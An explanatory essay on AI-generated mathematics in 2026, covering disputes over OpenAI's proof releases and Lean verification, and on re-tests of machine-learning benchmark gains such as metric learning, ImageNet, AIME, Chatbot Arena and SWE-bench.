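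This was a good literature search, and it made Bloom's site more accurate. But "found solutions" suggested to most readers that the model had solved the problems itself. Later models did solve some Erdős problems. Storyboard18 reported that several problems had moved from "open" to "solved" with credit to AI, and that in other cases the models had again helped by identifying earlier work.

The Olympiad was useful because it had a fixed number of problems, and other tests in 2026 did too. In February, experts published First Proof, a set of ten research problems they had already solved, at least a couple of which had previously been open for years. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten and shared its attempts. Since July, Epoch AI has tested models on problems that nobody has solved. Each model gets four runs at each problem,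 with at most a million tokens of output per run, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). Readers can work out how often a model fails on both tests, which they can't do when a company announces only selected successes.

### Ten results and a dispute about credit

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. Astra also wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI wrote that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

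This was wrong for two of the most exciting results. Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that one of them improved the best limit on how tightly balls can fit together in very high-dimensional spaces. Its proof depended on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller called the pattern "completely systematic" and said it pointed to research misconduct.

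The other result showed that some groups are not "sofic". A group is a set of mathematical objects that combine according to set rules, and a sofic group is one that simpler groups can approximate in a particular way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group was sofic. The key step of Astra's proof combined ideas from two papers that Andreas Thom co-wrote, from 2016 and 2019. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

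Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was less critical than Miller. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier ideas in the paper on groups, and he blamed a publicity effort meant to sound as impressive as possible. OpenAI later corrected its announcement.

The theorems are true, but Lean can't detect a missing citation, so the complaint about credit is still fair. The missing citations also exaggerated what Astra had done, because they suggested that people had made no progress for ten years and that the model had found something they couldn't. If the main ideas were already in print, Astra combined them, which is a different ability, though one that human mathematicians also use for much of their careers.

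The announcement was also unclear about cost. OpenAI said the tokens needed for the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which Howlett understood as the total for all ten and Willison (2026) understood as the cost of each one. Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

### The release of 6 October, with its denominators

OpenAI began training another model on 28 August. According to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by 21 September the model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing questions. On 6 October the company published a large collection of results, described in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. This time it included the number of problems the model had attempted.

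OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release within four days, and most of the percentages below come from its figures.

| Part of the release | Number | What the number counts | Share |
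|---|---|---|---|
| Posed to the model | about 4,000 | problems | |
| With some result | 372 | problems | 9% of those posed |
| Fully solved | about 234 | problems | 63% of the 372, or 6% of those posed |
| Solved in special cases only | about 100 | problems | 27% of the 372 |
| With a complete Lean proof | about 156 | probably problems | 42% of the 372 |
| Withdrawn within a day | 3 | manuscripts | 0.4% of the 722 |
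| Repaired by 10 October | 14 | probably manuscripts | 2% of the 722 |
| With prompts published | 10 | results | 3% of the 372 |

Counting manuscripts as problems overstates the model's success rate, because there were nearly two manuscripts for each problem covered. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by the 4,000 problems gives 18%, three times the share of problems that the model fully solved.

A mathematician with a similar open problem could expect the model to solve it fully about once in 17 tries, or 6% of the time. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier OpenAI announcement reported a far higher rate of 45%, presumably for a different set of problems. The 6% rate is still astonishing, because nobody had solved these problems before, and Leech and colleagues count at least three results of the kind that wins a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

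The results were also cheap to produce. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI put the average computing at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. Counting failed attempts, and assuming they cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

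Some of the results without Lean proofs contained errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one paper. The other two relied on that paper's construction. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics, and 17 withdrawals or repairs among 722 manuscripts is a low rate. But few people could have read much of the collection in four days, so the true number of errors was probably higher.

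The wrong sign also shows how errors spread when papers in one release depend on one another. One of the most important results is that no single method can always determine whether an equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new papers from the same collection, so a mistake in either could invalidate it.

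### Proofs that nobody has understood

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people still have to check that this statement matches the problem they care about. If someone mistakenly defined a kind of number so that no number fit the definition, Lean would accept a proof that every number of that kind is prime, because there are no counterexamples. By 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

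For some famous problems, the comparison is easy. OpenAI's collection included a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that they all lie on its centre line, at 1/2. The paper proved that none lie to the right of 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard library, so Leech and colleagues think it is unlikely to contain a mistake.

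A bound of 7/8 limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are below *x* to roughly *x*<sup>7/8</sup>, while the Riemann hypothesis gives roughly *x*<sup>1/2</sup>. For *x* = 10<sup>16</sup>, below which there are about 279 trillion primes, that is an error of up to 100 trillion instead of 100 million. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a whole vertical band of the strip, but the new bound was still very far from the 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis.

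Terence Tao guessed that people and AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis together around 2050. A month later, in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the model Claude had proved it after about six weeks of work. The Chinese news report *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, which members of the Lean community compiled and checked independently.

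The Riemann hypothesis is therefore true, and so are the many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming it. Nobody yet knows why it is true. Reading the code at ten lines a minute for 40 hours a week would take more than 13 years, and the reader might still not understand the idea.

Boston Review describes a smaller version of this problem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computing to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Hardly anyone doubted the result, but the British mathematician Frank Bonsall complained that he couldn't personally understand a proof with part of its argument "hidden away in a box". In 1998 Thomas Hales completed a computer-assisted proof about the densest way to stack spheres. Its referees gave up exhausted after years of trying to verify it, and Hales and his collaborators spent another 11 years putting it into formal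 language. Hales understood his argument before he had it checked, whereas the checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came before the understanding.

### Solving as a proxy for understanding

On 11 September 2026, before either result about the zeta function, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but argued that the companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

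In the past, they wrote, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Solving famous problems was a good measure of progress because nobody could do it without learning something important. A company can now have the solution without anyone gaining that knowledge.

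This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for raising it. The medallists make a convincing point about measurement, best illustrated by the 17 million lines of Lean. They also warned that mass production of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas, a prediction that is much harder to assess.

Within a week, more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding changes. Geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation, and later to computer-assisted proofs. The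 classification of finite simple groups, which people wrote over decades, runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can absorb. Nguyen thinks a community of mathematicians may be needed to interpret what an AI system produces, as is already the case with human work.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could be substantially faster. They used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that the assumption is false. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992.

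On a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra work the method requires, which is too little to matter in practice. But theorists now know that a belief behind many of their results was wrong, and two people have worked through a version of the explanation.

By 1 August, less than three months after announcing the unit-distance disproof, OpenAI had also listed five later papers that built on it or on its ideas. In one of them, four mathematicians refuted another conjecture, about how many different sums and products a set of real numbers must produce. OpenAI compiled the list itself, and a famous result probably prompts more follow-up work than most. Still, a machine produced a surprising result and people then learned from it, as defenders of visible results would predict.

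The difficulty is the number of proofs. If two people need three months to understand and simplify one machine proof, the 234 full solutions in OpenAI's October release would take them 58 years, or take 234 pairs three months. Mathematics has enough people for that, but they would have to stop their current work, and a company could publish the next collection before they finished.

### OpenAI's answer to its critics

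OpenAI responded in September by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. According to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), the mathematicians and the company agreed to set up AGMAI as an independent group instead. Its nine members are unpaid. One of them, Martin Hairer, had signed the medallists' declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), he insists that the group is "genuinely independent" of the AI laboratories and aims to represent the interests of mathematicians.

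The group collected more than 600 replies from mathematicians and issued AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) a week before the October release. The group asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside scientists can't use. If laboratories continued, the group wanted them to disclose the prompts, time and cost for each result and how many comparable problems the model had failed to solve. It also asked them not to use results as marketing.

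OpenAI followed some of this advice by disclosing the number of attempts and the average amount of computing used, and by promising to fund workshops on understanding AI's results. But it published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and it put the papers in its own GitHub repository, although the group had asked for one that no AI company controls. OpenAI defended testing unreleased models on research problems as a way to develop better tools for scientists, which it intended to release.

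That seems a real improvement on August, when nobody outside the company knew the number of attempts. But in early November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) complained that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems.

### What the proofs say about the model

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought the October release should disappoint anyone interested in AI itself. "AI once tried to be a science," he wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026). He complained that OpenAI hadn't described the procedure, architecture, training or failure rate. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had written each proof in one go or had improved it repeatedly with Lean's help.

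Marcus, writing in a hurry before a flight, was wrong about the failure rate, which can be calculated from the 4,000 problems posed. The rest of his complaint is sound. He said the model might be a real step toward AGI, or OpenAI might have combined Lean with artificially generated training data in a way that works only where a computer can check the answers. Either kind of model could have produced the same theorems, so it is impossible to tell from them which kind this is.

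Tests outside mathematics can also help. An early version of Astra produced the ten August results, and outsiders could test Astra on other tasks after OpenAI released it in September. Its high scores on ARC Prize's games can't come from a trick that works only in mathematics. But a computer can check success in those games too, and the October results came from a different model that the public couldn't use.

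An ablation would test Marcus's second possibility more directly. OpenAI could train two versions of a smaller model, one with formal proofs and one without, and compare how well they do in other areas, for example in law or in planning an experiment. If the training in mathematics helped with both, companies would have good reason to treat mathematics as a step toward general reasoning. OpenAI's ten summaries of the model's reasoning can't replace this comparison, because they describe how one model approached ten problems it solved.

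Open problems are nevertheless among the best tests available. Noam Brown of OpenAI recalled in the Sequoia interview how quickly models had exhausted successive mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school questions in 2024 to olympiad problems a year later. An open problem has no answer key and stays difficult until someone solves it. The October release showed that one model could do original work in geometry, algebra, computer science and most other branches of mathematics, usually from a single prompt. Those results are evidence against the view that language models can only repeat their training data.

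### Diversion in AI research and harm to mathematics

The episode provides little evidence that solving famous problems draws AI researchers away from other work. At the rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 per attempt, the 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million in total, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI may have spent far more on training the model in mathematics, and its staff spent time on the manuscripts. Nobody outside the company knows how much money or time this took, or what those people would have done instead.

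The company has published hundreds of results and very little about its method. The critics' theory predicts this, because results bring attention. But a company that wanted to keep its methods from competitors would do the same, even if it were studying them carefully in private. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods of AlphaProof, its 2024 Olympiad system, in a journal. That delay shows secrecy, but DeepMind may still have done the science.

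The evidence of effects on mathematics is better. Sixteen researchers wrote the Leiden Declaration after a workshop in the Netherlands and published it in June 2026. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration* lists the threats they identified, including exaggerated results, dependence on costly private models and a loss of control over what mathematicians study. In a passage that The Next Web quotes, the researchers warned policymakers that the technology industry has "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

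The authors also worried that companies would choose questions that show off their models but matter little to mathematicians. The October release gives only weak support for this worry. Leech and colleagues found that it covered 90 of the top 500 open problems on a list that AI systems had ranked by importance, and mathematicians had cared about many of these for decades. But mathematicians would not necessarily choose to work next on a problem they once thought worth solving.

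The most direct evidence comes from *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their probability of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months (Romero, 2026, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*). Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

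凤凰网 also reports that more than half of those who use AI in their research don't like using it, although over 60% pay for subscriptions themselves. About 17% of the 268 spend $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. Many pay because they are afraid of falling behind colleagues who use it.

The three authors, all at MIT, had planned to ask only colleagues in their own department, but the questionnaire spread from person to person. Worried people were probably more likely to answer it and pass it on, so the true share among young mathematicians may be lower than 70%. Some of those who said they intended to leave may also end up staying. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October, so the survey can't measure the effect of that release or of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

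The survey also can't separate the effect of AI's ability from the effect of how companies advertise it. A student has reason to worry if a model can solve their thesis problem in three hours, whether or not the company announces it. More careful announcements would have irritated Miller and Thom's field less and might have caused less panic among other people, but they wouldn't have made academic jobs much easier to get.

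Some of the harm does come from the way people release machine proofs. Scientific American reports that journal editors are receiving more of them than they can vet. An editor who spends a month checking a proof that its sender doesn't understand loses a month of mathematical work, at almost no loss to the sender. This diverts mathematicians from mathematics, but it isn't evidence about AI researchers.

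Mathematicians have begun to discuss changing what they reward. Thirty-two of them met at Harvard in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change their incentives as the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work shifts. It includes suggestions that departments could use immediately in reviews and hiring. Hiring committees used to be able to treat a hard theorem as good evidence that a candidate understood something new, but now they have to ask whether the candidate did.

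## Experiments that re-test reported gains

When a paper reports that a new method beats an old one by two points, the gain may come from the method, but it may also come from luck, extra tuning of the new method, or researchers' overfamiliarity with the test. No program can check which explanation is right the way Lean checks a proof, so someone has to repeat the comparison.

### How a two-point gain can vanish

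Suppose the laboratory with the handwriting program wants to know whether a new training method beats the old one. Each method has settings that researchers choose by trial, such as how strongly the program adjusts itself after a mistake. In each tuning trial, they train the program with one combination of settings and score the result. In this example the two methods are equally good, so for both, a random combination scores 91% on average, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

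Someone who runs several trials and reports the best one should expect to beat that average:

| Tuning trials | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% |
| 2 | 91.7% |
| 5 | 92.5% |
| 10 | 93.0% |
| 50 | 93.9% |

Suppose a researcher tries ten settings for her new method and reports a score of 93%. She runs the old method only with the settings from its original paper and gets 91%, so her paper shows a two-point gain. A colleague then tries ten settings for the old method and also gets 93%. Nobody cheated, but the reported gain came from trying more settings for the new method than for the old one.

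Even after equal tuning, two runs with identical settings start from different random numbers and give different scores, so a careful re-test trains each method several times with its chosen settings and reports the average and the spread. Those settings may also suit the benchmark's 2,000 pages better than other people's handwriting, and only a test on new pages can show this. If the new method came with a larger network, an ablation that restores the old network shows how much of the gain came from size.

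### Thirteen years of metric learning

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found most of these faults in a single field, metric learning. It trains a network to place similar pictures close together, so that a search with a photo of one bird brings up others of the same species. Papers from the preceding four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods about a decade old.

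Many of those papers had changed several things at once. A widely cited one from 2017 ran its own method on a network called ResNet50 and compared it with rivals that used an older network, GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 found the right bird species 48.7% of the time, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. The code for a 2019 paper included a setting that the paper didn't mention, which added two points on the bird pictures, according to a note in the code. Most researchers also checked their programs against the test pictures during training and reported the best result.

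The old methods looked worse than they were. Some of their low scores seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only a tiny fraction of the available comparisons between pictures and set one parameter to about ten times its best value. Most later researchers copied these scores instead of running the old methods themselves.

Musgrave and colleagues re-ran 14 methods on pictures of birds, cars and products sold online. They gave every method the same network, the same image processing and 50 rounds of automatic tuning on the training half of the data, then trained each method ten times with its best settings. Accuracy was roughly flat across methods from 2006 to 2019. On the bird pictures, one of the two oldest methods came first, with 68.1% of its top matches correct. On cars, it got 81.8% and the best newer method got 85.5%, a relative improvement of about 5%. Many papers had claimed improvements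 of more than 100%.

Testing every method with the same settings can also be unfair. FastAP, for example, did poorly with batches of 32 pictures, but caught up with the other methods on the bird pictures with batches of 256.

Many of these papers also gave theoretical explanations for gains that turned out to be false. Musgrave and colleagues point out that if a gain doesn't exist, any explanation of it must be wrong.

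### New pictures for an old test

In the ImageNet benchmark, on which a neural network set a record in 2012, programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. By 2019, researchers had been adjusting their programs against the same test photographs for almost a decade, and many suspected that the programs had become tuned to those particular photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a new test. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and roughly the same period as the originals, and hired workers to label them under the original instructions.

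Every program did worse on the new pictures. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 winner, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order hardly changed, and a simple formula predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each point gained on the old test corresponded, on average, to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. This ratio is more informative than the drop in accuracy, because it would have been below 1 if researchers had mostly been fitting their programs to the old pictures. Between AlexNet and the best program, accuracy rose 26.4 points on the old pictures and 28.2 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures that researchers had probably tuned against even more, the ratio was 1.7.

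The drop seems to have come from harder pictures. Recht and colleagues built two more versions of the new test from the same pool of photographs. On the photographs that workers most often picked as belonging to their category, programs scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. On the version closest to the original, they scored about 12 points lower. All the labels were correct in both versions. A score of 83% therefore depends on which pictures were selected as well as on the program, and so do comparisons with human accuracy.

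Musgrave's team found that most gains disappeared, and Recht's found that they held up, but the two teams had re-tested different things. Recht and colleagues tested whether later programs, taken as a whole, were better than earlier ones. Musgrave and colleagues isolated the idea each paper advertised and tested whether it had caused the gain. A program can be much better than its predecessor because it has a better network, even if the idea it is famous for adds nothing. If someone had tested the metric learning programs of 2017 on new bird pictures, the one built on ResNet50 would probably have kept its lead, and its advertised idea would still have been wrongly credited for that lead.

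The size of a test also affects how much scores vary by chance. ImageNet's original set has 50,000 pictures, so at 80% accuracy, the random choice of pictures typically moves a score by only about 0.2 points, which is far too little to produce a 26-point gain.

### Thirty questions

Many language model researchers have relied on a much smaller test, the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It has 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on this and two other tests. Only the random numbers that a model uses to choose its words changed between runs, yet accuracy on the AIME varied by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points.

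If one run has a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin of error for the difference between two models, each averaged over *n* runs, is

1.96 × 5 × √(2/*n*),

which falls to two points only when *n* reaches 48. A group that reports a two-point gain on this test from one run of each model has therefore shown almost nothing.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested several small models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning. Most of these groups had started from the same model, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME over ten runs. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but in the re-test its three models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on the 2024 AIME, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. FastCuRL beat the starting model by 7.6 points on the 2024 questions, but by only 4.7 on the 2025 ones.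 Of the models built on DeepSeek's, only DeepScaleR was clearly better across the benchmarks.

Other gains held up when re-tested. Reinforcement learning helped models that had not already had DeepSeek's reasoning training, raising one from 64.3% to 79.4% on a set of 500 problems. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model also helped. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, improved on its starting model from 12.3% to 30.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 7.3% to 26.0% on the 2025 AIME.

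The re-test showed that several research groups had announced improvements without running their models enough times to tell whether the improvements were real. These results concern small models in early 2025 and don't show that reinforcement learning fails. Companies have since used it in far more capable models.

Re-testing was possible because the models were small and anyone could download them. Tuning every method equally takes much more computation. Musgrave's team needed about 8,400 training runs before the final comparison, because they tested 14 methods on three image datasets, with 50 rounds of tuning and four runs per round. Nobody can do that with a leading language model, because training one even once takes months. Outsiders also don't have the data or code to repeat the training. They can check a score by repeating the test, but they can seldom find out what caused it.

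### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began in 2023, has no fixed questions to learn. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores, so that a model with a lead of *d* points should win a share of

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

of its contests with the lower-rated model. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

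When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score that put one of them second on the LMArena leaderboard. The score belonged to an experimental chat version that Meta didn't release. LMArena later tested the version that people could download, and it ranked far lower.

Meta also made unusually many attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data from two million contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the launch. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none. An undisclosed policy let a few companies try many versions and publish the score of only one.

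As with the handwriting laboratory, the best of many attempts looks better than a typical one. The team entered two identical copies of one of its own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. Assuming that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would beat their average by only about 20 points. Companies can gain more by entering versions that differ. The team's two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The paper's simulations are less helpful because it reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

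Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the organisers disputed the paper's conclusions. In the companies' defence, trying several versions and keeping the best is a normal way to develop a product. If people really prefer that version, it deserves its higher score, and new votes after release would remove the part of the score that came from luck. But a rival with one entry has no versions to choose between, and readers of the leaderboard couldn't tell which companies had several.

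The Arena also gives companies data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from its contests, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received about 30%. The team trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. On a test that closely tracks the Arena, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training examples, but the model improved little on other tasks. The experiment demonstrates Goodhart's law unusually directly, because the team raised the measure on purpose and then checked whether anything else had improved.

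### Whether the score measures the ability

A benchmark gain can be replicated every time and still not reflect the ability the benchmark is named for. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers introducing language model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are disputed. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

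AIME contestants can't use calculators, so the exam's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues observe that a model that does well on such questions may still struggle with larger numbers.

These figures describe what researchers wrote down, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately often. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of problems in evaluating language models, rightly warns, in relation to the 16%, that a missing statistical test doesn't mean a reported difference is noise. A two-point gain on 30 questions needs such a test far more than a 26-point gain on 50,000 pictures, which hardly needs one.

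Many coding benchmarks give a model a fault in a real program and run automatic tests on its patch, the change it makes to the code. People who maintain such a program also have to read the patch and work with it later. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with its staff's judgement of whether patches were ready to use. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR's staff then examined 15 patches and judged that none was ready to merge into the program. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of those. Those four patches lacked proper tests of their own, and most also lacked adequate documentation.

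That study was tiny, and METR's staff don't maintain the two projects. In March, METR (2026) repeated it on a larger scale with four people who maintain the projects they reviewed. They assessed 296 patches that five models had written for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real software faults, and 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know who or what had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the automatic tests.

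Some of the rejected patches had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the fault at all. But the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after a maintainer complains, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR also found that the maintainers' verdicts improved more slowly than the test scores from one model to the next, but this result was weak and disappeared when METR counted only the models that had been the best of their time.

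### Re-tests of newer models

The newest model in METR's second study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. Much of the 2026 work has re-tested the benchmarks themselves.

In February, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them, or about 82, had serious flaws. In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the record at the time was 80.9%.

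A model can solve some of these flawed problems if it has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the program's later release notes. With some prompting, OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of certain problems or their official solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

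METR had found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. When its maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems, they would have merged a patch for only one of them. Both results can be right, because OpenAI chose the problems that were hardest for its model and checked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged patches that models had written. A bad patch can fail a test that would also reject a correct one.

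On the 731 public problems of the successor benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Even if the best model had solved every sound problem, it must have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. This is possible because some broken problems had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix would pass. Much of the rise may still reflect real improvement, but we can't determine how much from these scores.

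Code that people have accepted provides evidence that doesn't depend on automatic tests. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI merged into its Codex program between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor's merged changes would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models made the time estimates, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But acceptance into a working program is closer than a benchmark score to what METR's maintainers were judging.

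### A defence of rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He defends them by arguing that a benchmark can rank programs correctly even when its scores are wrong, and that competition on shared tests drove real advances. The ImageNet re-test supports both claims. Anyone who picked a program by its rank in 2018 would have made nearly the same choice using the new pictures, and the programs really had improved.

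Hardt and Avrim Blum have also described a mechanism that could explain why years of competition led to so little overfitting to the test pictures. Their Ladder algorithm, designed for machine learning contests, reports a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin. The other competitors learn only that they haven't won, which gives them little help in fitting a program to the hidden answers. Researchers may follow this rule without intending to, because they build on the record holder and ignore most of the programs that scored lower. Recht and colleagues consider this one of two plausible explanations. The other is that the programs were too similar for any of them to fit the old test pictures unusually well. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to choose between the two.

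Hardt's defence is weaker for language models because companies train them on different and largely undisclosed collections of text, whereas ImageNet's competitors had mostly trained on the same pictures. If one model's training text included more of the test than another's, the ranking may reflect that difference. Rankings can also hide differences that users care about. In METR's second study, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than the Claude models. On Chatbot Arena, two copies of the same model landed several places apart. Rankings are most trustworthy when the gaps are large, the test is large, and everyone has prepared in roughly the same way. According to Quanta Magazine, Hardt considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

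### Ideas instead of scores

In the position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes that researchers judge a paper by its idea rather than treating a higher score as its main contribution. He defines an idea as a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does. The idea has to predict a visible pattern, which he calls a signature, and the researcher then designs an experiment to look for it.

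His hypothetical example is the idea that a longer prompt makes a language model more likely to stay on the prompt's subject, because of how its attention mechanism weighs earlier words. If so, the similarity between prompt and output should rise in language models as prompts grow from about 10 to 200 words, but not in an older type of network that lacks this mechanism. If the similarity doesn't rise in the language models, the idea is wrong. The researcher can test this with modest equipment and without setting any record.

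The woman who shuffled the words in old letters ran this kind of experiment. Diaz-Rodriguez also thinks his standard would let in researchers who can't afford large experiments, whose simple ideas reviewers now tend to reject for lack of scale.

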